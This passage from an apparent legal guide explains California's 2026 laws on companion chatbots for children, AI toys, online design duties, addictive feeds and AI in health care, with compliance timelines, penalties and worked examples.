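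Suppose she proves that she lost a $60,000 fee and that the advertisement brought in $400,000 of sales. She has to prove only the gross revenue, while the company has to prove its expenses. If it can document $310,000 of expenses, its profit is $90,000, and it owes her that plus the lost fee, or $150,000, before punitive damages and attorney's fees. If its records support only $250,000 of expenses, it owes $210,000.

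An unintended resemblance is the difficult case. Some viewers may think the woman looks like a local newsreader, while others see no likeness. The company may have a good argument that it did not knowingly use the newsreader's face, but this argument weakens once she writes to complain. Before publication, the company can run a reverse image search on the main faces and ask a few people outside the team whether they recognize anyone. If they do, generating a new face is easier than arguing over the resemblance.

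## Serving children and running companion chatbots

On September 10, Newsom signed five laws that change companies' obligations to children online. SB 1119 and SB 867 concern companion chatbots, AB 2246 and AB 1709 concern the design of online services, and AB 2 concerns injuries caused by social media. MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that he signed 13 child safety bills that day.

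### SB 243, the existing law on companion chatbots

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026, to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California (an "operator"). If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. The operator must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express thoughts of either to a crisis service. Without a protocol, the chatbot may not engage with users. From July 1, 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

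SB 243 has extra rules for users the operator knows are minors. The operator must tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026). Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

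CalMatters (2025) reported that some child safety advocates preferred AB 1064, a stricter bill that Newsom did not sign. SB 1119 includes much of what they wanted. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with an AI chatbot.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's rules for known minors on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until July 1. During those six months, operators must still meet their duties toward all users and warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. An operator should keep its existing child safeguards running, because switching them off would save little and would look very bad in a negligence suit.

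### What SB 1119 adds, and when

Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*, a press release for the bill's three authors, describes SB 1119 as the most comprehensive law of its kind in the country. Tobey and colleagues write that no other US law requires operators of companion chatbots to assess risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits. CalMatters (2026) has the chaptered text, with older drafts below it on the same page.

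| Date | Duty under SB 1119 |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | Determine users' ages, or protect every user as a child |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, safeguards for children, limits on advertising and data use |
| January 1, 2028 | First test of safety controls with children and parents |
| January 1, 2029 | First audit, for operators with at least $500 million in revenue |
| January 1, 2032 | Audits for smaller operators |

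A child is anyone under 18. The law exempts colleges that offer a chatbot only in educational settings and employers that offer one only to their staff.

### Deciding whether the product is a companion chatbot

SB 1119 uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot as an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and sustaining a relationship over multiple interactions. The definition depends on what the product can do, so a company can't avoid the law by marketing it as an assistant or a tutor. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that New York's law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain user history or start conversations unprompted. California's definition is slightly broader because it doesn't mention these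 abilities.

The definition excludes:

- bots used only for customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance
- video game characters that can discuss only the game
- stand-alone voice assistants that do not sustain a relationship or tend to provoke an emotional response.

Because the first exclusion includes the word "only," it is hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant that summarizes reports but also comforts lonely users. An operator that relies on an exclusion should test whether users can get the bot to have personal conversations, and keep the results.

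### Establishing users' ages

An operator can either determine each user's age or give all users the protections that the law gives children. Under the second option, the default settings stay locked until the operator has actual knowledge that a particular user is an adult.

The Digital Age Assurance Act, which applies from January 1, 2027, sets the main method for determining a user's age. Orrick, a law firm that tracks children's online safety laws, explains how it works. When someone sets up a phone or computer, the operating system asks for the user's birthdate or age. It then sends an age bracket, not the birthdate, to app stores and developers. A developer must request this signal when a user downloads and launches its app, and must treat it as the primary indicator of age unless it has clear and convincing information that the age is different. The act treats the developer as knowing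 the user's age even if the developer ignores the signal, including on a linked website.

When no age signal is available, SB 1119 applies the age rules in SB 976, a 2024 law on addictive social media feeds. From 2027, those rules require a company to reasonably determine that a user is not a minor, under regulations from the Attorney General. These rules will matter most in early 2027, because many existing users will have no signal at first. Operating system providers have until July 1 of that year to collect ages for devices set up before 2027. Chatbots that exist only as websites will probably depend on the SB 976 rules for longer.

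An operator that bans children avoids most of SB 1119's requirements, but it still has to determine users' ages and publish a high-level description of how it does so.

### The risk assessment

From July 1, 2027, an operator that admits children must complete a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. The assessment must cover four harms:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
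- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy
- illegal discrimination.

For each harm, the operator summarizes its test results. It also describes its methods, cites the public benchmarks and research it consulted, and names or describes any outside experts who helped. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running its own tests. It must then reduce the risks it found and document how it did so. One assessment can cover several comparable chatbots.

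The final text mentions assessments only for new and substantially modified chatbots, so an unchanged chatbot already on the market appears to need none at first. An earlier draft required one for existing chatbots by July 1, 2027. Few operators will benefit from this change for long, because any update that materially changes functionality or performance counts as a substantial modification. Replacing the underlying language model would normally qualify.

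The operator must also publish a child safety policy that explains its age checks, default settings, crisis procedures and limits on data and advertising.

### Defaults and safeguards for children

Four settings must be in place by default, and only a parent can change them:

- The chatbot does not carry earlier conversations into new ones.
- Push notifications are off.
- A continuous session lasts no more than one hour.
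- Total chatting time is no more than two hours a day across all of the operator's companion chatbots.

If the child's account has no linked parent account, these settings cannot be changed. The memory rule is looser for users aged 16 and 17. They can reopen a stored conversation if the operator does not use it to build a lasting profile, and memory can be on by default if effective controls stop it from weakening the safety measures. Operators must also let parents block all access for a child under 16, and must actively promote these controls.

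The operator must have a crisis protocol that refers children to a suicide hotline or similar service. If the operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either notify a linked parent or give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line. If notifying the parent risks serious harm to the child, it must provide the crisis line instead. If the operator has notified a parent, or knows that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must keep the account and the relevant records for at least three years.

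SB 1119 also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging with sexual material. The same requirement covers behaviors that companion products use to hold users' attention: simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, claiming a special understanding of the child, discouraging breaks, praising the child excessively, and encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. A general content filter will miss many of these behaviors because each sentence can look harmless on its own, so operators will need to test long conversations.

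An operator may not sell children's data gathered through the chatbot or use personal information from the chat to target advertisements. It may still show labeled, age-appropriate advertisements based on the child's age, approximate location, device or any interest the child shows in a product during that session. For example, if a child mentions soccer shoes, the operator may show an advertisement for them but may not add that interest to a profile.

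### The independent child safety audit

An operator with at least $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year needs its first audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot, if that is later. It then needs an audit every two years. It also needs an extra audit before substantially modifying a chatbot if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

The chaptered law contains two versions of section 21814, which sets out the audit rules. The second applies because AB 1405, which creates the state's registry for AI auditors, also became law. It omits the first version's rules on auditors' independence and its requirement that the lead auditor certify the results under penalty of perjury, although the official digest still mentions that certification.

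The auditor checks the operator's policies, the measures it took against each risk, the tests of those measures, and the authority of the senior staff in charge. The report must explain any material departures from the law. Within 30 business days of receiving the audit, the operator must send the Attorney General a summary and a responsible officer's attestation that it is accurate. The operator must also post a shorter summary on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. The operator must keep its copy and the documents the auditor needed for as long as the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward.

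### Suits by a child or parent

A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent acting for the child, can sue for damages, attorney's fees and a court order. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. The suit must be based on a failure in the crisis protocol, the child safeguards, the default settings, the notice that the chatbot is AI, or the measures against harmful behavior. A family cannot sue just because the operator skipped a risk assessment or sold data. The final text does not list the punitive damages offered in earlier drafts, but it allows any other relief that a court considers proper.

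Public prosecutors can enforce the whole law and seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. For a large operator, these penalties could far exceed the damages in a private suit. If an operator's negligence disabled the time limits for 10,000 children, the penalties could reach $50 million.

To prepare for either kind of case, an operator should keep dated records of its settings, model versions, crisis referrals and test results so it can show which safeguards were active on a given day.

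### Toys with companion chatbots: SB 867

SB 867 is the second companion chatbot law Newsom signed on September 10. From January 1, 2027, until January 1, 2031, nobody may make or sell a toy with a companion chatbot, offer one to a retailer, or hold one in stock with the intent to sell it. According to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), a toy is a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. The ban has no exception for toys made before 2027, so retailers need to clear these toys from their stock before the ban starts. A doll that plays recorded phrases remains legal because it has no companion chatbot.

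Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, argued in *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* that toys such as AI-powered teddy bears lacked proper safeguards, citing researchers who found that some would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected that a draft covering products for anyone under 18 could ban tutoring tools, and that a temporary ban only postpones the safety problem. Legislators lowered the age to 16. The second objection is still fair, because the law sets no safety standard for toys to meet when the ban ends.

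SB 867 places the toy ban under SB 243's liability rules, so an injured buyer can sue a toy company. WilmerHale overlooks SB 867 when it concludes that only SB 1119 allows private suits.

### Why courts blocked parts of the old children's design law

Online services without a chatbot may have duties under AB 2246. The bill replaces the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which drew on a similar UK law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026).

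NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged the 2022 act in federal court. The act required companies to assess whether their products could expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that risk. In 2024, the federal appeals court for the western states found that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions about content and pushed them to censor it. A district court later objected to vague terms such as "materially detrimental" and "best interests of children".

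AB 2246 keeps much of the old act but omits or rewrites the provisions the courts rejected, according to the California State Assembly's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026).

| Subject | 2022 act | AB 2246 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Required | None |
| Preventing harm | Ban on data uses that are "materially detrimental" to children | Reasonable steps against four listed risks |
| Exceptions to data limits | A compelling reason in children's best interests | Specific exceptions, such as data the product needs |
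| Contracts | No special rule | Child can void terms that resulted from a design feature |
| Maximum penalty per child | $2,500 if negligent, $7,500 if intentional | $5,000 if negligent, $15,000 if intentional |
| Time to fix violations | 90 days for companies in substantial compliance | None |

The new framework has stricter penalties but requires less paperwork from companies, so WilmerHale's description of it as similar but stricter is only partly right. Companies that process data about children they know to be under 16 may still need a risk assessment under the CCPA regulations.

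### Who must follow AB 2246, and what it requires

The law applies to businesses under the CCPA whose online service, product or feature is "likely to be accessed by children", again meaning anyone under 18. The text at CalMatters (2026) lists six indicators:

- The product is directed to children under the federal children's privacy law.
- Reliable audience evidence shows that a significant number of children routinely use it.
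- It carries advertisements marketed to children.
- It is substantially similar to a product that many children routinely use.
- It has design elements known to interest children, such as games, cartoons, music or celebrities who appeal to them.
- The company's own research shows that children are a significant part of the audience.

The law does not specify how many indicators a product must meet or what share of users is "significant". A tax calculator for landlords should fall outside the law, but the operator of a music site should assume that the law applies even if they never ask users their age.

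A covered business must estimate users' ages through the Digital Age Assurance Act or give everyone the same privacy protection as children. Default settings must offer a high level of privacy, and policies must use language that suits the children likely to read them. If a parent or another user can monitor a child's activity or location, the child must see an obvious signal while being monitored. The business may not profile children by default, with narrow exceptions. It also may not collect data the product does not need, use manipulative designs to obtain more data, or reuse information it collected to estimate age.

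A business must take reasonable steps to prevent the same four risks that SB 1119's risk assessment covers. It does not have to monitor or remove other people's content, or stop children from viewing any kind of media.

The contract rule is the hardest to apply. A child can void a term that the child or a parent agreed to "as a result of a design feature". A countdown timer that pressures a teenager into an annual subscription would probably count, but almost every online contract involves some design feature. Until courts narrow the phrase, companies should keep copies of their sign-up screens and make refunds easy. Only public prosecutors can seek penalties, and the law creates no private right of action.

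### Addictive features for users under 16: AB 1709

AB 1709 prohibits covered platforms from providing addictive features to users under 16. The final law names two, autoplay and addictive feeds, and lets the Attorney General add others by regulation (CalMatters, *AB 1709*, 2026). An addictive feed selects or ranks other users' posts based on information about the viewer or the viewer's device. Platforms may show a child a feed of posts only from accounts the child chose to follow, as long as nothing else about the child affects the selection and videos do not start automatically.

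The law's findings criticize endless scrolling, but its definition of the banned features does not mention it. An endless list of posts in date order from accounts the child follows is therefore lawful unless the Attorney General adds endless scrolling to that definition. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026), however, lists endless scrolling as banned.

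A covered platform is a website or app of any size that offers an addictive feature as a significant part of its service. The law exempts services where users interact only through purchases or consumer reviews, and feeds used primarily for cloud storage.

Children under 16 may keep their accounts if the platform removes the addictive features. Otherwise, the platform must delete the accounts and associated personal information. Parents cannot consent to an exception. SB 976 continues to apply to 16- and 17-year-olds, and it allows an addictive feed with verifiable parental consent.

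The law also requires "reasonable measures" to keep the features from users under 16 but does not define them. The one specific duty is to verify a user's age before providing an addictive feature, which means checking adults too. Beyond that, a sensible program would:

- keep autoplay and personalized feeds off until the age check is complete
- apply the restriction on every device and in the logged-out version
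- investigate reports that a user is younger than the signal indicates
- retest the restriction after each major update.

Records of this work can help a platform in court, because a court setting a penalty must consider the platform's good-faith efforts, along with its size and the severity and duration of the violation. The maximum penalty per affected minor is $25,000 for a negligent violation and $50,000 for a knowing one, so a negligent violation affecting 400 minors could cost $10 million. Only public prosecutors can sue. A new e-Safety Advisory Commission will advise the state on age checks and harmful design, but it has no power over companies.

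### Higher damages for injured children: AB 2

Companies in California already have a duty of ordinary care, and people they injure through negligence can sue. AB 2 leaves that standard unchanged for social media platforms. It raises the amount a platform may owe when it fails in that duty and injures a child, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2 (Lowenthal)* (2026) explains.

The bill repeated an unsuccessful proposal from 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2 (Lowenthal)* (2025) describes a 2025 draft with amounts starting at $5,000 per violation and a maximum per child. Legislators amended the bill again in June 2026, so platforms should take the amounts from section 1714.02 of the Civil Code, not from summaries of that draft.

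Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, who wrote the bill, argued that platforms "will change their design when it hurts them in the wallet", according to KALW's *Bill aims to increase penalties for social media abuse of minors* (2026). He thought Meta's recent settlement of a major child safety lawsuit was too small to have that effect, though he put it at $17.1 billion over ten years. A family still has to prove negligence and show that it caused the injury, which is difficult when a child uses several platforms. Federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so these cases tend to focus on how the platforms are designed.

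### Objections to the new rules

**Age checks.** The Digital Age Assurance Act relies on the age the account holder enters, so most people do not have to upload an identity document, but a child can enter a false age. The age signal should be most accurate when a parent sets up the child's device. It is least useful on a shared family tablet, and the act does not impose liability when someone other than the registered user is using the device. The fallback checks could be more intrusive, depending on what the Attorney General accepts.

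**Privacy.** SB 1119 requires operators to detect signs of crisis in children's conversations and keep some of their most sensitive messages for years. A teenager who fears that a parent will find out may stop asking for help. The law partly addresses this by letting the operator offer a crisis line instead of contacting a parent. But once the operator knows of serious self-harm, it must notify a parent if practicable. Elsewhere the law makes an exception for children whom the notice would endanger, but this clause does not repeat it. Operators should get legal advice on such cases before writing their protocol.

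**Free speech.** AB 1709 originally followed Australia in banning accounts for children under 16, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, warned in its *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026) that courts would probably strike down the ban and that the precedent could harm other child safety laws. Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal replied that even the original version restricted only platforms with addictive designs. The final law is easier to defend because children can keep their accounts and read the same posts. SB 976 offers some support for this view, since courts have blocked several of its provisions but not its section on addictive feeds, according to Orrick. SB 1119 may be more vulnerable to a challenge because it limits what a chatbot can say to a child, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment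 protects a chatbot's output.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* records that a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce found the bill too prescriptive. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to its overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network feared it would cost startups disproportionately. The final law removes the overlapping rules for minors and delays audits for smaller operators until 2032. Small companies must still follow the safeguards, which may cost a startup more than the audit.

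### Example: a homework app with a chat character

Suppose a company with $40 million in annual revenue runs a homework app. The app has 80,000 users in California, 72,000 of them under 18. A cartoon owl explains math problems, remembers earlier conversations, asks about the student's day and sends a message when the student has been away.

The owl is probably a companion chatbot. Students do not use it only for productivity, which weakens the argument that it is a productivity tool. The exemption for colleges does not apply because the company is not a college. The company could try to take the owl outside the law's scope by limiting it to schoolwork and removing the personal conversation, but it decides to keep the character and comply.

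**Ages.** The app requests the age signal from each device. One student's signal identifies her as an adult, but her profile lists her as a seventh grader. The company should treat her as a child, because the profile may be clear and convincing evidence that the signal is wrong. Users without a signal get the child settings until the company establishes their age.

**Time and memory.** A 14-year-old chats with the owl for 50 minutes before dinner and 55 minutes afterward. He has 15 minutes left that day, unless a parent has changed the limit. The company keeps the ordinary exercises available because the limit covers only chatting. By default, the owl no longer recalls past conversations, but it can use the student's chosen grade level because the law does not count educational preferences as memory.

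The company has to remove "I missed you" and "I understand you better than your teacher" from the owl's script, but it can keep "That step is correct." If a student asks whether she has a learning disability, the owl suggests talking to a parent or teacher instead of attempting a diagnosis.

**Assessment and audit.** In September 2027, the company plans to switch to a new language model. It must first complete a risk assessment that includes tests of long conversations with simulated students of different ages. Its revenue is below $500 million, so the audit rules do not apply to it until 2032.

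**A crisis.** A student tells the owl that he plans to hurt himself, and a software fault stops the referral to a crisis line. If he is harmed as a result, his parents can sue. If the fault affected 30 children in similar conversations, prosecutors could also seek up to $150,000 for negligence.

AB 2246 applies to the app because the company's revenue is above the CCPA threshold and its product is for children. The parent dashboard therefore needs a signal that tells students when a parent is monitoring them. The app also has a page of study videos made by other students, which it ranks by viewing history and plays automatically. If the page is a significant part of the service, AB 1709 bars this ranking and autoplay for users under 16. The company replaces the page with a list that students search by topic and play videos from manually.

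AB 2 does not apply because the company's revenue is far below the law's $100 million threshold. The marketing team also wants to sell a plush owl for young children. An ordinary stuffed toy is fine, but until 2031 SB 867 prohibits one with the chat character inside.

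## Using AI in health care and therapy

On September 30, Newsom signed two of the session's four bills on AI in health care: AB 1979, on clinicians' professional judgment, and SB 503, on bias in clinical software. Both take effect on January 1, 2027. The same day, he vetoed the other two, AB 2575, on clinicians who override software, and SB 903, on AI in psychotherapy. AB 1979 and AB 2575 are easy to confuse because both concern professional judgment, but the governor's announcement of a law that lets doctors use their own judgment refers to AB 1979.

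Two older laws also apply. Since January 2025, AB 3030 has covered generative AI messages to patients, and since January 2026, AB 489 has covered AI that implies it holds a health care license. Separate rules govern health insurers' use of AI to approve or deny care.

| Bill | Status | Who it covers | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Law from January 1, 2027 | Health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices, group practices; health chatbot businesses | AI may not do licensed work on its own |
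| SB 503 | Law from January 1, 2027 | Developers and deployers of clinical decision support | Reasonable efforts to find and reduce biased effects |
| AB 3030 | In force | Health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices, group practices | Disclaimer and human contact details on AI-generated clinical messages |
| AB 489 | In force | Developers and deployers of AI | AI may not pass for a licensed professional |
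| AB 2575 | Vetoed | Nobody | Would have protected clinicians who override software |
| SB 903 | Vetoed | Nobody | Would have required licensed review of AI in psychotherapy |

### AB 1979: work reserved to licensed professionals

AB 1979 applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) requires them to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed providers can exercise independent professional judgment whenever a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to independently perform a clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person, or to direct or guide unlicensed staff in performing one. The official digest omits the ban on directing or guiding unlicensed staff, which matters to any clinic where medical assistants follow prompts from software.

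Software may mark a suspicious area on a scan for a radiologist, but a hospital must not let it issue the final report. If assessing a caller's symptoms requires a nursing license, a medical assistant must not do it by following an AI system's instructions. Trainees working toward a license may use such tools under supervision. The law also exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as reminders.

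AB 1979 does not define "independently". The law is hardest to apply to tools that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the images, and it has no exception for them. Until a licensing board gives guidance, a clinic can reduce its risk by having a licensed clinician review each result before anyone acts on it.

Legislators softened the bill considerably. The amendment history in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) shows that one version barred facilities from basing a clinical decision solely on software and several would have made violations by facilities a crime, but legislators removed both rules. The California State Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the July version, so its account of penalties is out of date.

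Under the final law, the state's medical boards can discipline physicians, and licensing boards can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practicing without a license. The law sets no fine for hospitals, but prosecutors could try suing under the unfair competition law, and an injured patient could cite a violation as evidence of negligence.

### Health chatbots and messages to patients

AB 1979 also brings health care chatbots under the Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, California's medical privacy law. The definition covers generative AI that gives human-like answers, is marketed by a business as supporting health services, and uses information about a person's health or wellness for that purpose. A business that offers such a chatbot to help people manage their health information or a medical condition must meet the same confidentiality standards as a doctor's office. A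 general-purpose assistant not marketed for health probably falls outside the definition, even if users ask it about their symptoms.

The confidentiality act lets people sue over a negligent release of their medical information and claim $1,000 each without proving a loss. If a chatbot company exposed 20,000 users' conversations, the claims could reach $20 million.

AB 3030 applies when a health facility, clinic, physician's office or group practice uses generative AI to produce messages about a patient's health. Each message must include a disclaimer saying that AI generated it, along with instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of a letter or email, stays visible throughout an online chat or video, and comes at both the start and the end of an audio message. Messages about billing and scheduling are exempt, as is any message that a licensed provider, such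 as a nurse, reads and reviews before it is sent.

AB 489 prohibits AI systems and their advertising from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed person is providing the care or advice. Calling a symptom checker "Dr. Lee" would clearly risk violating the law. Each prohibited use is a separate violation, and the licensing boards can act against both the developer and the deployer. The law does not stop a chatbot from giving health information if the company describes the chatbot honestly.

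### SB 503: who must look for bias

SB 503 imposes different duties on developers and deployers, according to the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 503* (2026). Summaries disagree on whether it covers deployers. Tobey and colleagues and the governor's announcement mention only developers, while Wiley's *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* includes both.

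| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Identify systems with a known or reasonably foreseeable risk of biased impacts | Yes | Yes |
| Reduce the risk | Reasonable efforts | Reasonable and proportionate steps |
| Provide documentation | Yes | Only if it is also a developer, with an exception for internal tools |
| Monitor the system regularly | No | Yes |

A deployer is a health facility, clinic, physician's office or group practice that uses a clinical decision support system. "Clinical decision support system" covers AI that aids decisions on diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency is therefore covered, even though the digest leaves out timing.

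A biased impact is an adverse effect on someone's access to care, quality of care or outcome because of a protected characteristic. The law uses the list of protected characteristics in the state's main civil rights statute for businesses, which includes race, sex, disability and primary language, but not age. Hospitals should test for age bias anyway, because federal law prohibits age discrimination in health programs that receive federal money.

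Developers must document each system with an identified risk, describing its intended uses, training data, evaluation, known risks and recommended monitoring. They must provide the documents at the first sale or on request, whichever comes first, and again after material updates. A hospital can therefore request the documents for software it bought years ago. Developers may rely on recognized industry standards or regular impact assessments to meet the documentation duty.

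*SB 503*, a fact sheet from the office of Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, the bill's author, cites a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software used past spending as a measure of illness. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same needs, the software underestimated how sick Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software did not use race as an input, so a hospital cannot rule out bias just by checking the list of inputs.

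Earlier versions of SB 503 required reports to the state and independent audits, according to CalMatters (2026), but the final law requires neither. GovBuddy's summary still mentions annual reports. SB 503 has no penalty of its own, and complying with it is not a defense to a discrimination claim.

### AB 2575: the vetoed bill on overrides

The enrolled text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026) had two parts. The first barred employers from retaliating against a direct patient care worker solely for deciding to override or rely on clinical software. The worker still had to meet the standard of care and follow the employer's written policies, except a policy that required deferring to the software.

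Under the second part, a company that developed, modified, selected or deployed the software could not argue in a lawsuit that a clinician's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", a later event that relieves the company of liability. The company could still argue that the clinician was partly at fault.

Newsom objected that the retaliation rules would make the Labor Commissioner decide clinical questions beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The bill said the commissioner need not decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. But a hospital accused of retaliation would often have replied that the worker's care was poor, and the commissioner would have had to weigh that evidence. The veto message did not discuss the bill's second part, so it is unclear whether Newsom would have accepted that part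 as a separate bill.

### SB 903: the vetoed bill on psychotherapy

SB 903 would have limited AI in psychotherapy mainly to administrative and supplementary support, such as scheduling and preparing notes. Under the enrolled text in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), a licensed professional had to review and approve any use of AI to:

- make therapeutic decisions
- generate recommendations, assessments, diagnoses or treatment plans
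- detect emotions or mental states
- triage or screen people
- communicate with patients therapeutically, unless the FDA had cleared the tool for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law.

The bill also required patients' consent before AI recorded or transcribed a session and prohibited companies from presenting companion chatbots as therapy. It passed the Senate 40 to 0 and the Assembly 74 to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

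Newsom considered the restrictions too broad, particularly the need for a professional to approve routine screening decisions, but invited further work. SB 903 allowed AI to give patients a standard questionnaire and score it, but required a professional to step in once the score informed a decision about urgency or level of care. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. That shortage helps explain why people turn to chatbots, but it also supports Newsom's concern, since extra approvals take up clinicians' time.

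Therapists still have legal duties despite the veto. California's wiretap law requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation, so a therapist needs the client's agreement before using an AI note-taker to record a session. Medical confidentiality laws apply to the notes, and AB 489 applies to chatbots presented as licensed therapists. AB 1979's rules on professional judgment don't cover every private practice, because the law defines a group practice as one formed by physicians. Therapists can voluntarily follow SB 903's consent and review rules, which would also prepare them if legislators propose a narrower bill.

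### What nurses, hospitals and developers argued

The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979 and AB 2575. In its fact sheet *A.B. 2575* (2026), the union argued that clinicians must be able to override AI without retaliation, and that developers and deployers should be responsible for harm. A press release on National Nurses United's website added that companies should not be able to "scapegoat" the health care worker who used the tool. The union also wanted employers to tell workers when AI was used in patient care, but the enrolled version of AB 2575 no longer required this.

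A coalition of hospitals, physicians, health plans and life sciences companies opposed AB 2575. In a letter published by the California Hospital Association, the coalition warned that workers would have "unrestrained authority" to override software without review or supervision, and that this could harm patients. The warning overstates workers' authority under the final text, which kept the standard of care and let employers act on other evidence of poor work. The coalition's concern about liability is stronger, because the bill would have removed a defense that developers and hospitals can still use.

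The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) argued that AI helps clinicians detect cancer and deteriorating patients earlier, and opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The California Medical Association and TechNet also opposed an earlier version, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Later amendments replaced an absolute duty with a duty to take "reasonable steps", which gives hospitals flexibility but leaves them to work out which steps are enough.

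After the vetoes, union leader Lorena Gonzalez told Johnson that more work remained, "especially to regulate AI in healthcare". Nonalgorithmic similarly argues that California has left judgment with clinicians but added no protection for those who resist a system their employer has bought and encouraged them to use. A hospital can address much of this problem in its own policies.

### Steps for a hospital

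1. List every tool that uses AI, including features inside the electronic health record and software that individual departments bought. Record the vendor, version, users, patients affected and what happens after each output.
2. Sort the tools by what they do in practice, using the table below. A product sold as a note-taker belongs with clinical decision support if it also suggests diagnoses.
3. Write an override policy. It should let licensed clinicians depart from an output within their scope of practice, record a short reason and call a senior colleague when unsure. The hospital can review overrides afterward, but it should not set targets for how often staff accept the software's advice.
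4. Test for bias before using a tool, after major updates and at regular intervals. Compare missed cases and false alarms between groups of patients, and record what the hospital did about any gap.
5. Renegotiate vendor contracts. The hospital needs the SB 503 documents, notice of updates, access to logs and help with bias testing. It should resist any clause that makes clinicians responsible for every error they fail to catch.

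| What the tool does | Main rules to check |
|---|---|
| Books appointments, sends reminders or processes payments | Usually outside AB 1979's limits and SB 503 |
| Writes messages about a patient's health | AB 3030 and AB 489 |
| Predicts, recommends or ranks patients for clinicians | AB 1979 on professional judgment; SB 503 |
| Acts alone or instructs unlicensed staff | AB 1979's bans |
| Answers health questions from the public | AB 489; medical confidentiality under AB 1979 |
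| Scores nurses or other employees | SB 947 and AB 1883 |

Suppose a hospital tests its alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on a year of records. That year, 500 patients developed sepsis. The alert identified 320 of the 400 whose primary language was English (80%), but only 62 of the other 100 (62%). At the 80% rate, it would have caught 18 more patients. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The hospital would not have found it by reviewing only the alerts that fired, because the missed patients triggered no alert.

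This might happen because the software relies on symptoms in nurses' notes, which are shorter when no interpreter is available. The hospital could arrange faster interpreting, add manual checks for these patients and ask the vendor to retrain the model.

### Example: a nurse overrides a sepsis alert

Suppose that at 2:10 one morning in 2027, the software warns that a patient recovering from surgery may have sepsis. Hospital policy requires the nurse to examine the patient and call a physician if there are signs of infection. The nurse checks the chart, attributes the fast pulse to pain and dismisses the alert without going to the bedside. By 6:40 the patient is in septic shock, and he later loses a leg. In the previous month, 540 of the unit's 600 sepsis alerts were false.

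A court would ask what a reasonably careful nurse would have done. Disagreeing with the software is not negligent in itself, but skipping the examination is hard to defend. The nurse's defense would be much stronger if the nurse had examined the patient, recorded normal findings and checked again half an hour later.

The hospital is normally liable for its employee's negligence. It may also be directly at fault if it knew that 90% of alerts were false and did nothing, or if it assigned too many patients to each nurse. AB 1979 protects the nurse's ability to make the decision, but it does not excuse negligence.

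**The physician** has little exposure if nobody called, but could be liable for ignoring a call.

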